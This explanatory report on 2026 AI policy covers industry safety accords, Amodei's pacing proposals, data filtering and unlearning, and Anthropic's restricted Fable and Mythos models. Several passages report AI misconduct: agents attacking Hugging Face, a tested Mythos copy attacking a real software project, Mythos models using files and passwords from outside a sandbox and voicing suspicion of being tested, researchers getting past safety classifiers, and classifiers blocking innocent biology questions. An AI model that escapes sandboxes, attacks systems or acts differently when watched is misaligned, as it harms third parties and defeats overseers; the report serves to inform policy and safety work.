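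On the day the order came out, OpenAI called on Congress to make testing compulsory for the most powerful models. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* attributes this to both real concern and commercial interest, since compulsory reviews would suit large, well-funded companies and could shut cheap Chinese models out of the American market.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and with Greg Brockman of OpenAI. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces most of its text, under which each company promises four layers of control:

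1. monitoring its models during training and deployment, for dangers such as biological weapons and for unintended hacking
2. an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks it again
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems

The signatories acknowledged that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." For now, the accord adds no legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model, so each company can choose its own auditor and largely decide how its models are tested.

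That is a little harsh, because a public promise gives employees, investors and journalists something to hold a company to. The first layer also covers models during training, when the worst incidents of 2026 occurred. Neither Article 5 nor the June order covers that stage. But if an auditor found a model dangerous and the company trained a bigger one anyway, nobody could use the accord to stop the company.

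### Amodei's proposals on pace

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed the accord and wants to go much further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called on the whole industry to pace its development of new capabilities. He stressed that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

Amodei's first reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, a claim for which there is reasonable but disputed evidence. His second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more skilled swarm could take over much of the internet's equipment and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This forecast was about models that did not exist yet, and he gave no calculation for it in the essay.

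Amodei's account of why delay would help now is more persuasive. When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because nobody could say what they would do with the time. The models of that period could hardly act in the world or deceive anyone, so studying them for signs of dangerous behaviour was like studying human psychology in bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He thinks that if researchers had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability, and spent it on alignment, they could greatly reduce the danger. In terms of differential development, he is claiming that safety research has become productive enough to justify a delay.

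The September essay set out three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Governments would help them do this, because competition law may forbid some such agreements. Democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with China and other authoritarian states.

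Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support. Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI and preserve American dominance.

#### Five principles for a law

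On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the general idea into an outline for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes all five principles:

1. Risk assessment. A company would assess the dangers whenever it began training a frontier model or started using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
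2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine each frontier model for risks such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The government could block a release, and could also block training or internal use.
3. Embedded evaluators. Outsiders with access like that of employees would check whether a company's safety practices are adequate and whether it follows them.
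4. A speed limit on self-improvement. The law would prevent recursive self-improvement in its full form.
5. Pacing the frontier. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The principles differ widely in strictness. Risk assessment is a form of disclosure and is close to what SB 53 already requires. The second principle's power to block training is close to a licence, and no American law has anything similar for AI. The fifth depends on capability as well as time. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report, explains that officials could stop a model's training or use if its abilities passed certain limits and its safeguards had not improved to match. Companies would have a reason to invest in safeguards, because better ones would let them move faster.

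For the fourth principle, Amodei suggests a waiting period. A frontier model with significantly greater capabilities could not help improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend this considerably, as Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması* reports. This would give people time to study the new model before it helped build another. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor to keep the chain reaction under control.

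A simple calculation with invented numbers shows the possible effect of such a wait. A company finishes a new model on day 120. Each new model, once the company is allowed to use it for research, makes research 1.5 times as fast as the previous one did, and every model takes the same amount of research to build. The company keeps using older models during the wait.

| Waiting period | Fifth new model arrives | Gap between fourth and fifth |
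|---|---|---|
| None | Day 313 | 24 days |
| 14 days | Day 331 | 28 days |
| 60 days | Day 384 | 38 days |
| 90 days | Day 413 | 47 days |

With no wait, the gaps between models shrink so quickly that the company would produce an endless series of models before day 360. That can't happen in reality, because training takes time however good the ideas are, but it is the runaway that Amodei fears. Any fixed wait rules out this runaway. A 90-day wait delays the fifth model by 100 days, while a 14-day wait delays it by only 18. But a wait slows the acceleration without stopping it. Even with the longest wait, the gap between models falls from 120 days to 47, because older models keep improving and helping.

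Andrew Yoon of the safety non-profit CivAI objects to this in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. He argues that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, and that the industry could get dangerously close to full self-improvement. Amodei could answer that an agency could lengthen the wait, and that his fifth principle is meant for progress that is too fast overall. But he has given no number for that principle, and the whole disagreement could depend on what the number is.

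Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, would make pacing conditional. Under the plan they and their colleagues describe in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, the government would first work out what level of automated AI research is likely to be seriously dangerous. It would wait until companies passed that level before encouraging them to move resources from the riskiest research into safety work or into spreading existing AI. Fist and Khan aren't sure the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, but in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* they recommend preparing for it, partly because more than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies had asked their government to support work on the necessary tools. Their approach gives up less if the danger turns out to be exaggerated, but it relies on officials noticing in time that a company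 has crossed the line.

#### What Anthropic has done itself

Anthropic has adopted weaker versions of some of these rules. After training any model that advances the frontier, it waits 14 days before using the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. It also postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied by January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company used the time to move staff into security and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

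He called the six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, replies that outsiders cannot confirm the delay, because they never saw the original schedule and won't see training begin. Anthropic's share prospectus in October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. Tech Trenches accepts that the delay is probably real, since false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, but notes that commercial products still came out as usual that autumn.

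The 14-day rule has a similar weakness. Anthropic decides what counts as safety research, and the boundary is unclear because work that makes a model follow instructions better can also make it more useful. An embedded evaluator could in principle check whether Anthropic is keeping to the rule, but rivals currently have no way to know, so they have little reason to copy it.

### Objections to pacing

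The most detailed criticism comes from people who share Amodei's fears. Zvi Mowshowitz, on the blog thezvi, supports compulsory risk reports and audits but doubts that they would have "teeth". Major companies already test their models, and a company could write a report that met every formal requirement but revealed little. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety document to comply with SB 53 and keeps another as its real policy. He also thinks that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

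The power to block a model is a partial answer, since it would have consequences. But officials could use it only for an "unacceptable risk", which Amodei hasn't defined. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, two researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that nobody knows how to reliably determine how dangerous a particular model will be, so judging models case by case would give companies official approval to carry on dangerously. If they are right, the second and fifth principles both fail for this reason, and only rules that don't need such a judgement, such as a fixed wait or a halt, would work.

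Mowshowitz also complains that Amodei asserts his main premise, that careful companies can make the risks very small, instead of arguing for it. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but he doesn't explain in the essay why he is confident or how he would discover that he was wrong. The case for pacing over a halt depends on this premise. Slowing down should be enough if alignment is mostly a question of care and time, but if nobody has a method that would work on a superintelligence, it only delays the danger a little, as Miotti has argued.

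Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", citing the threat from authoritarian states, the benefits of AI and his belief that safe development is possible. Mowshowitz would like him to say whether he would want a pause that every country joined. If he would, he and the advocates of a halt disagree mainly about diplomacy; otherwise, they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

#### Who decides

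Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, objects more to Amodei than to the measures he proposes. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but observes that he was not worried enough to delay taking his company public. Karpf thinks Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself and favours only rules that give Anthropic an advantage, such as compulsory versions of tests it already runs.

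Karpf's best argument concerns the embedded evaluators. Amodei had cited bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Karpf replies that this works because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. He adds that an evaluator who does the same work as Anthropic's employees for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for a job there, and one who is paid as much as they are probably depends on industry money. He compares the arrangement to the one between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, before Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001.

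Amodei answers part of this in his second essay, published ten weeks after Karpf's article. He calls for compulsory rules and writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that does not go along with the others could endanger the public. He also wants states to be free to set stricter rules, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with the law. He had already asked governments to require evaluators in his first essay. But a legal duty to admit evaluators does not settle who pays them or where they work next. A public agency could do the evaluations with its own staff, though it would still have to compete with AI companies' salaries.

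Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, agrees with many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. According to Bullock, the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft in October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when catastrophe was imminent. Both provisions conflict with the November essay. Amodei has since promised to make passing the five principles one of his priorities, so observers will be able to check whether Anthropic's lobbying changes.

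#### Whether incumbents would benefit

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects from the opposite side. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he argues that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and then shut out newcomers. He adds that Amodei takes great care to align AI but makes no effort to align the officials who could switch it off.

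The charge that safety rules protect established firms is plausible, because such firms in many industries have used them to keep out competitors. How much it applies to AI depends on the rule. A start-up making videos will not reach a threshold of 10^26 training operations, and SB 53 spares smaller developers its heaviest duties. For a company that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, a compliance department is a minor expense. A licensing requirement is a greater danger to newcomers, because established companies know the officials and have been through the process before, and a slow or hostile agency could delay a challenger for years.

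A waiting period might even help challengers. If it applied only to models more capable than any already available, it would restrict the leader while followers used their own models freely and caught up. That would hurt Anthropic more than most companies. Chinese companies would be among those catching up, which also explains why Amodei ties his plan to export controls on chips, a block on Chinese access to foreign data centres and better protection against theft.

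Le Pogam's point about officials is harder to dismiss, because a government that can block any frontier model can punish a company for its politics or demand favours in return for approval. Amodei asks for a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions, which would probably mean published criteria and a right of appeal. These would make abuse harder, but they would also make it slower to stop a dangerous model.

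Congress is unlikely to settle these questions soon. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but Trump opposes binding rules. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects Democrats to have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House of Representatives. Overriding a veto takes 67 and 290, so a strong law on pace would need many more Republican votes. Wiblin thinks protecting model weights and tightening chip exports already have enough support from both parties, and compulsory reporting of incidents might too.

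## Whether dangerous capabilities can be separated from useful ones

Amodei's plan to hold models back until their safeguards catch up depends on developers knowing how to build them. Similarly, a ban on one kind of AI works only if companies can keep making other kinds without producing the banned one by accident. Developers could build a general model and then remove or restrict access to its dangerous capabilities, or they could build a more limited system that never had them.

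### Leaving it out of the training data

The most direct way to keep a language model from learning something is to leave out the text that teaches it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with knowledge that might help someone make a biological weapon. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and on 550 billion tokens, and varied only the training data. As a safe proxy for weapons knowledge, they used facts from related fields, such as virology and gene editing, that are harmless in themselves.

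Their filter had two stages:

1. Another language model drew up a list of telltale terms from 24,453 biology documents, and a program searched the training data for them. Nearly 92% of the documents passed this check and stayed in.
2. A small classifier, trained on labelled examples, read the remaining documents and estimated how likely each was to contain the unwanted knowledge. Those above a set score came out.

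The second stage keeps harmless documents from being removed just because they contain flagged words. The strictest version of the filter skipped this stage and removed everything the word search had flagged, more than 8% of the data. Even with both stages, filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

The researchers tested the models on a public set of four-option questions, but always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. So they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder version in which a model had to rate each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. Their scores for common sense, reading and academic subjects outside biology hardly changed.

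Anyone who holds a model's weights can train it further, so O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred training steps, often far fewer. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The researchers admit this isn't much in absolute terms, since each attempt took about 17 hours on two chips. They suspect good training material would be harder to get than computing time. The harmless dataset and test they used had cost more than $200,000 to make.

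The experiment also used only small models with no training in conversation, and its questions covered facts, not laboratory skill or planning. No defence in the study held against every combination of attacks, and a filtered model could still use dangerous information it was given. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this last weakness could be useful, because a company could train a filtered model and connect it to a library of sensitive papers only for vetted users.

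Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on behaviour. Other researchers who removed toxic text from training data sometimes produced models that were easier to provoke. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a precise fact comes from a small number of documents, whereas rudeness or a willingness to help with a harmful request requires no precise knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds that filtering limits broad fields of knowledge more effectively than narrow behaviours. This makes filtering less useful against loss of control. Developers can list the papers that explain how a virus spreads, but there is no obvious set of documents whose removal would have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face.

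#### Filtering word by word

Removing a whole document because it contains a dangerous sentence also removes the harmless text around it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead filtered the training data by individual token. Their models were too small to show weapons capabilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, a closely related field. They tested two versions, one in which the model could read the medical tokens but wasn't trained to predict them, and another in which a blank replaced each one.

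The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents instead produced only about a 30-fold reduction by the same measure. The filtered models scored near chance on medical exam questions, and one produced the statement "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Biology scores fell slightly, and scores in other subjects were unaffected.

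The effect grew with the size of the model, up to 1.8 billion parameters, which is encouraging because frontier models are far larger. But a much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the ones it has. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls it an open question whether the method carries over from text to models trained on biological sequences. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left certain viral genomes out of its data, but other researchers later improved some of its risky abilities by training it on those genomes.

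Companies use cruder methods than those in the research. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the developers of Beam, a language model, removed duplicates, pornography and personal information from the training data, and that future filtering will detect individual harms.

Filtering also carries a political risk, because the methods that remove virology from training data could also remove mentions of a massacre in a country's history. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use alignment methods, points out that newer filters can remove abstract ideas and viewpoints as well as keywords. Someone who tampers with public data could also shape other companies' models without those companies knowing. These risks are a reason to require developers to publish what they filter. O'Brien and colleagues found that no leading developer did so in any detail.

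### Removing knowledge after training

Training a frontier model again from scratch costs a fortune, so researchers would like to delete knowledge from a finished one. They call this *unlearning*. Rathi and Radford compared their filter with a leading method called RMU, which starts with two collections of text, one to forget and one to keep. As a model reads, each layer of its network produces a pattern of numbers. RMU adjusts the weights to reduce

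(distance from a random pattern, on text to forget)² + α × (distance from the original pattern, on text to keep)²

The first term scrambles the model's processing of the dangerous subject, and the second, weighted by α, protects its processing of everything else. A related method, circuit breaking, pushes the patterns for dangerous text away from their original direction instead of towards a random one.

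These methods work well in ordinary use. In the Deep Ignorance experiments, circuit breaking matched data filtering overall and slightly beat it on the multiple-choice questions. Circuit breaking also made a model worse at using dangerous information that a user supplied, which filtering couldn't do, so the two work best together.

But most of the deleted knowledge seems to stay in the network with its use blocked, and a little further training can remove the block. O'Brien and colleagues found that the protection wore off even after training on text unrelated to biology, so a company could undo it by accident while adapting a model to its own business. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, restoring medical ability after RMU took about a thirteenth as much retraining as restoring it after the strictest word-by-word filter.

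Two newer methods fall between filtering and unlearning. The first steers dangerous knowledge into a small set of weights during training, then removes those weights before release. This gives the developer one model with the dangerous ability for trusted users and another without it. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) instead trains a single model to use the knowledge only after a marker that the provider's software inserts. This costs less than maintaining two models, but the dangerous knowledge remains in the model everyone uses, and the provider has to keep control of the marker.

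Both ideas assume that some people should have the dangerous ability. In biology, those people include a fair number of researchers, and in computer security they include nearly everyone in the field.

### Why software is harder than biology

Data filtering suits biology because much of the hazardous knowledge is specialised. A model can draft a contract or repair a spreadsheet without knowing which mutations help a flu virus spread through the air.

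Even in biology, dangerous capabilities can't be cleanly separated from useful ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the germ it protects against. Captopril, a common drug for high blood pressure, came from research on snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. A filter that removed every paper on toxins would also remove the early history of captopril.

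In software, hardly any dangerous knowledge can be removed separately from useful knowledge. An attacker and a defender both read code, look for a mistake and work out what it would let someone do. Their work differs only at the end, when the attacker writes an attack and the defender writes a repair. If Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from general improvements, as Anthropic believes, removing hacking manuals from the training data would leave much of that skill intact, and removing program code would ruin the product.

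Fixes can help attackers too, because a published fix shows them where the flaw was. The Hacker News (2026) describes tests in which Mythos Preview started from a public notice of a flaw in the Linux operating system, along with the fix. It produced working attacks in under a day each, for a few thousand dollars or less in computing. Such attacks threaten anyone who is slow to install the fix.

The same skill is also useful for defence. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 150 organisations starting in April, and they reported more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems, according to TechSpot.

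A finer line can be drawn between finding a flaw and building a working attack on it. Since version 5.1, Anthropic has let its public model, Fable, find flaws but not build attacks, according to the company's *Made with Fable 5.1*. This restriction also limits defenders, because security firms build attacks to prove that a flaw matters, and clients pay them to break in before a criminal does. Anthropic sends such work to a weaker model unless the customer has special access.

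### One model in two forms

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Anthropic lets almost anyone use Fable but restricts what it will answer. The company lifts some of those restrictions for Mythos but limits who can use it, at first to selected defenders of important software.

Fable relies on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check conversations for signs of misuse. When one detects a request about hacking, dangerous biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival's model, an older and weaker Claude model answers instead, and Fable tells the user. Anthropic reported at the launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. In tests where nobody tried to evade the classifiers, they kept Fable from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks. Outside testers spent more than 1,000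 hours looking for a general way past them and found none, though the UK AI Security Institute made some progress in a short trial. Anthropic doubts that any company can prevent such bypasses completely, so it aims to make them slow and expensive enough to catch.

Some people were affected much more than the 5% average suggests. At launch Anthropic blocked almost every question about biology, because it preferred an overcautious release to a later one. When attackers are rare, even an accurate classifier blocks far more innocent questions than dangerous ones. Suppose a million biology questions include 100 from people planning harm. A classifier that catches 99% of those and wrongly stops 5% of the others blocks 99 dangerous questions and about 50,000 innocent ones, or roughly 500 innocent questions for each dangerous one. Cutting the 5% error rate to 0.5% lowers that to about 50.

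Anthropic has narrowed what it blocks. An update in August cut the biology questions sent to a weaker model by about 85%, mostly by letting through everyday questions about health and schoolwork. Virology, toxicology and the design of molecules stayed blocked, so professional biologists still couldn't use Fable for research. For programmers, version 5.1 cut hacking-related interventions per session by about 60%. Version 5.2, in November, made further cuts of about 60% in security blocks and 40% in biology blocks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If the two security cuts compound, about a sixth of the original blocks remain. Anthropic says the protection is as strong as before. Much of the early overlap between dangerous and useful requests evidently came from imprecise classifiers, and the remaining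 overlap is mostly in professional work.

Anthropic gives vetted professionals access to Mythos through two programmes, one for security and another, developed with the US government, for the life sciences. Pharmacies and explosives dealers have long controlled access in much the same way. But this approach favours people with an institution behind them. In the autumn, only a set of American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and a lone programmer who maintains a vital piece of free software may find it harder to get approved than a bank does.

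The June export controls on both models show how hard it is to agree on what counts as a safeguard failure. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers got Fable to identify some software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing, and in one case to produce a demonstration attack. Anthropic then found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could produce the demonstration, so by its account the bypass gave nobody a new ability. The company still trained a new classifier, which stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless programming work. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Officials and the company have since worked with others on a common scale for the severity of such failures.

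A company that restricts what a model may answer can do so without telling users. Claude Fable 5 launched with a hidden limit on its usefulness for AI research, and researchers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage". The company withdrew the policy within a day or so (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Limiting help with AI research has a respectable safety rationale, because recursive self-improvement depends on that skill. But a researcher who doesn't know about the limit may mistake a deliberately poor answer for the model's best one.

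#### What a fence leaves untouched

Restrictions of this kind control what customers can get out of a model but do not change the model itself, so a thief who copied Mythos's weights would have the full model without the classifiers. A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot make users run a classifier with it. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that models with public weights trailed closed ones by only six to twelve months, so restricting one company's model mostly gives defenders more time.

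Restrictions on what a model can be used for don't make the model better behaved, either. Anthropic said at the launch that Fable's alignment would be similar to that of Mythos because they are the same model. The company itself uses the unrestricted version, as did the UK testers whose copy of Mythos 5 attacked a real software project in July.

Training can change behaviour to some degree. Anthropic gave successive models more than 1,800 tasks inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computer environment, where most tasks were impossible without breaking out. Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39% of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The models became more capable over the same months, so a dangerous tendency can fall while useful ability rises. The figures are less reassuring because the newest models also voiced more suspicion that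 they were being tested, which Anthropic concedes makes their behaviour elsewhere harder to predict.

### Systems that are less than general agents

All of these methods start from a general model and try to subtract something. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, would rather not build the most dangerous combination to begin with. His 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* describes three properties that an AI system can have to a greater or lesser degree. *Autonomy* is independence of action, *generality* is breadth and adaptability, and *intelligence* is competence at mental tasks. Familiar systems differ widely on them:

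| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum cleaner | High | Low | Low |
| Mammogram reader | Low | Low | High, in its field |
| Driverless taxi | High | Low | High, in its field |
| Chatbot of 2023 | Low | High | Moderate |
| Frontier AI agent of 2026 | High | High | High |

Aguirre objects only to systems like the one in the last row, which he thinks nobody should build until their makers can guarantee they are secure. He calls the acceptable systems "Tool AI" and claims they can give people almost everything they want from AI. On safety, he says only that they are probably manageable in principle.

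The scheme is clearer than most definitions of superintelligence because it explains why a very capable system might be acceptable. It is weakest on autonomy. Breadth and competence mostly come from training, but a programmer can make a chatbot much more autonomous in an afternoon by connecting it to a few software tools and telling it to keep working until it finishes a task. A rule against high autonomy would therefore have to cover how people run a model as well as how companies train it.

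Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, wants to take the goals out of the model itself. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and answers questions but has no aims in it. Present chatbots learn to imitate people and then to please them, and Bengio thinks both kinds of training can teach a system to deceive or to protect itself. The Scientist AI would learn to propose theories that account for its data. It would treat a sentence on a website as evidence that somebody wrote it, which is weaker than evidence that it's true. To answer a question it would average over the theories:

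P(answer) = the sum, over all theories, of P(answer if the theory is true) × P(theory given the evidence)

Suppose one theory, with a probability of 70%, implies a 10% chance that a new compound damages the liver, and a rival theory, with a probability of 30%, implies a 90% chance. The weighted average is 0.07 + 0.27, or 34%. A system that used only the more probable theory would confidently report 10%. Bengio would use the same averaging to supervise other AI. The Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm before an agent acted, and block the action if the chance was too high. With a limit of 20%, it would block the compound if it averaged the theories, but allow it if it used only the more probable one.

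Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea. There are far too many possible theories to consider them all, so a real system could only approximate the sum, and nobody knows how accurate the approximation would be in the unusual cases that matter most. An honest adviser is also easy to turn into an agent. A person can repeatedly ask it which action would best achieve some aim and then take that action, and a short program can automate the process.

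### The pressure towards agents

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that tool AIs end up becoming agents. His essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, gives two reasons. The title jokingly attributes the incentives of customers and engineers to the AIs themselves.

One reason is commercial, since an agent can act immediately, whereas a tool only gives advice that a person must read and act on. If two firms trade shares with equally good software and one requires a human to approve every order, that firm will trade too late. As the software improves, human approval adds less value while causing more delay.

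Branwen's other reason is that agents will also be more intelligent. A system that can choose what to look at, what to compute next and which experiment to run learns faster than one that only receives data people give it. Suppose a researcher wants to find the dose at which a drug becomes toxic, to within a thousandth of the possible range. Testing random doses would take on the order of a thousand measurements, but a researcher who chooses each dose can halve the remaining range every time and finish in ten. Branwen extends this argument to a system's internal computation, where it can learn which line of thought to pursue and when to stop. Engineers train these internal choices by the same trial and reward as actions in the world.

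He was largely right about the direction. Reasoning models from 2024 onward learned to choose their own steps and quickly overtook models that answered directly. Anthropic advertised Fable 5 as able to work unaided for longer than any earlier Claude model, and said its lead grew as tasks became longer and more complex.

However, Branwen's argument is about incentives, and laws exist partly to override incentives. CFCs were better than their early substitutes in several ways, and companies gave them up because governments required it. Branwen's reasoning shows that a voluntary preference for tools over agents would not last, and that under a law restricting agents, the gains from cheating would increase as agents improved. It doesn't establish how much people would lose by obeying the law.

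### Breast cancer and mathematics

A narrow AI system improved breast cancer screening in a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. The software gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read the low-risk images, and two read the high-risk ones, with suspicious areas marked. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. Gommers and colleagues reported in The Lancet in January 2026 that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, without causing more false alarms. Interim results had shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

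Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other. Doctors diagnosed a further 82 and 93 women between screenings, so the detection rates were 338 of 420 (80.5%) and 262 of 355 (73.8%). Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but its count between screenings was only 11 lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers might have been safe to leave until the next screening, or might never have caused harm. The health benefit is therefore probably smaller than the gain in detection, but it came with much less work and no obvious danger.

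This system would not help a hacker and cannot act on its own. It needed a clearly defined task, a very large set of images with known outcomes, and a doctor to make the decision. A country could ban every frontier model and still keep this system. A well-aimed limit wouldn't slow this kind of life-saving AI, so Andreessen's claim that slowing AI leads to deaths doesn't apply here.

In mathematics, general models have surpassed the results of earlier specialised systems. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by combining AlphaProof, a system built to write formal proofs, with a system specialised in geometry. A year later general language models reached gold. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, Retraction Watch reported that month in *OpenAI withdraws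 three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. Most of the attempts had begun with a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. The same day OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem concerning which calculations are hard even to approximate. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Scott Aaronson wrote that a specialist who had worked on the problem for years said the proof introduced a completely new construction.

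Aguirre could still cite part of this as support, because mathematics may be the field where a very powerful system is easiest to contain. Proving a theorem takes generality and intelligence, but the result is a text, and the model can write it without a bank account or internet connection. If the proof is written as machine-checkable code, a small, well-understood program can check it, so nobody has to trust the model. The Xena Project reported in November that about 45% of OpenAI's papers came with such code.

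Dangerous capabilities can be hard to separate from useful ones because the same model can have both. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and took 30 hours to turn the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check. According to Help Net Security, the same underlying model, in its Mythos form, rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software flaws. A lab could keep such a model offline and use it only for proofs, but it would still have built the hacking ability and would have to guard it.

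Drug design falls in between, and is probably a better guide to what we would lose by stopping at tools. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 open-source programs that predict and design proteins, most of them narrow, and asked for molecules that would bind to 12 targets in the body. Nearly half of its designs worked in laboratory tests, where 10–15% is typical. In another test, on the shells of viruses used in gene therapy, Mythos-class models beat dedicated protein models without any special training. This is evidence against the idea that narrow systems will always perform better in their own field. But human scientists can run the protein programs too, only more slowly. Anthropic's own experts estimated that Mythos 5 made parts of their design work about ten times as fast. Trials in patients take years either way, so a new drug would take longer to arrive without such a model, but nowhere near ten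 times as long.

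## Banning superintelligence while permitting other AI

A country that wants to ban superintelligence but permit other AI, such as mammogram software, needs a definition that courts can apply. Campaigners began with a short public appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. Its signatories ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, a former White House adviser. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" and calls for a prohibition on developing it, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and once there is also "strong public buy-in".

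Those two conditions make the prohibition temporary in principle, but someone would have to decide when they had been met. Scientists would need to agree on the safety of a system nobody had built, using evidence from weaker ones. Public buy-in could mean a referendum, a vote in parliament or a favourable opinion poll. An appeal can leave these questions open, and probably gains signatures by doing so, but lawmakers have to be more specific. Their drafts differ considerably on what to ban and for how long.

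### The Sanders and Casar bill

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Their ban is permanent, with no conditions for lifting it, although a later Congress could repeal it. Over those three weeks they described the banned systems in three ways. The descriptions appear in their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*; in a press release of the same day, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*; and in the release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted.

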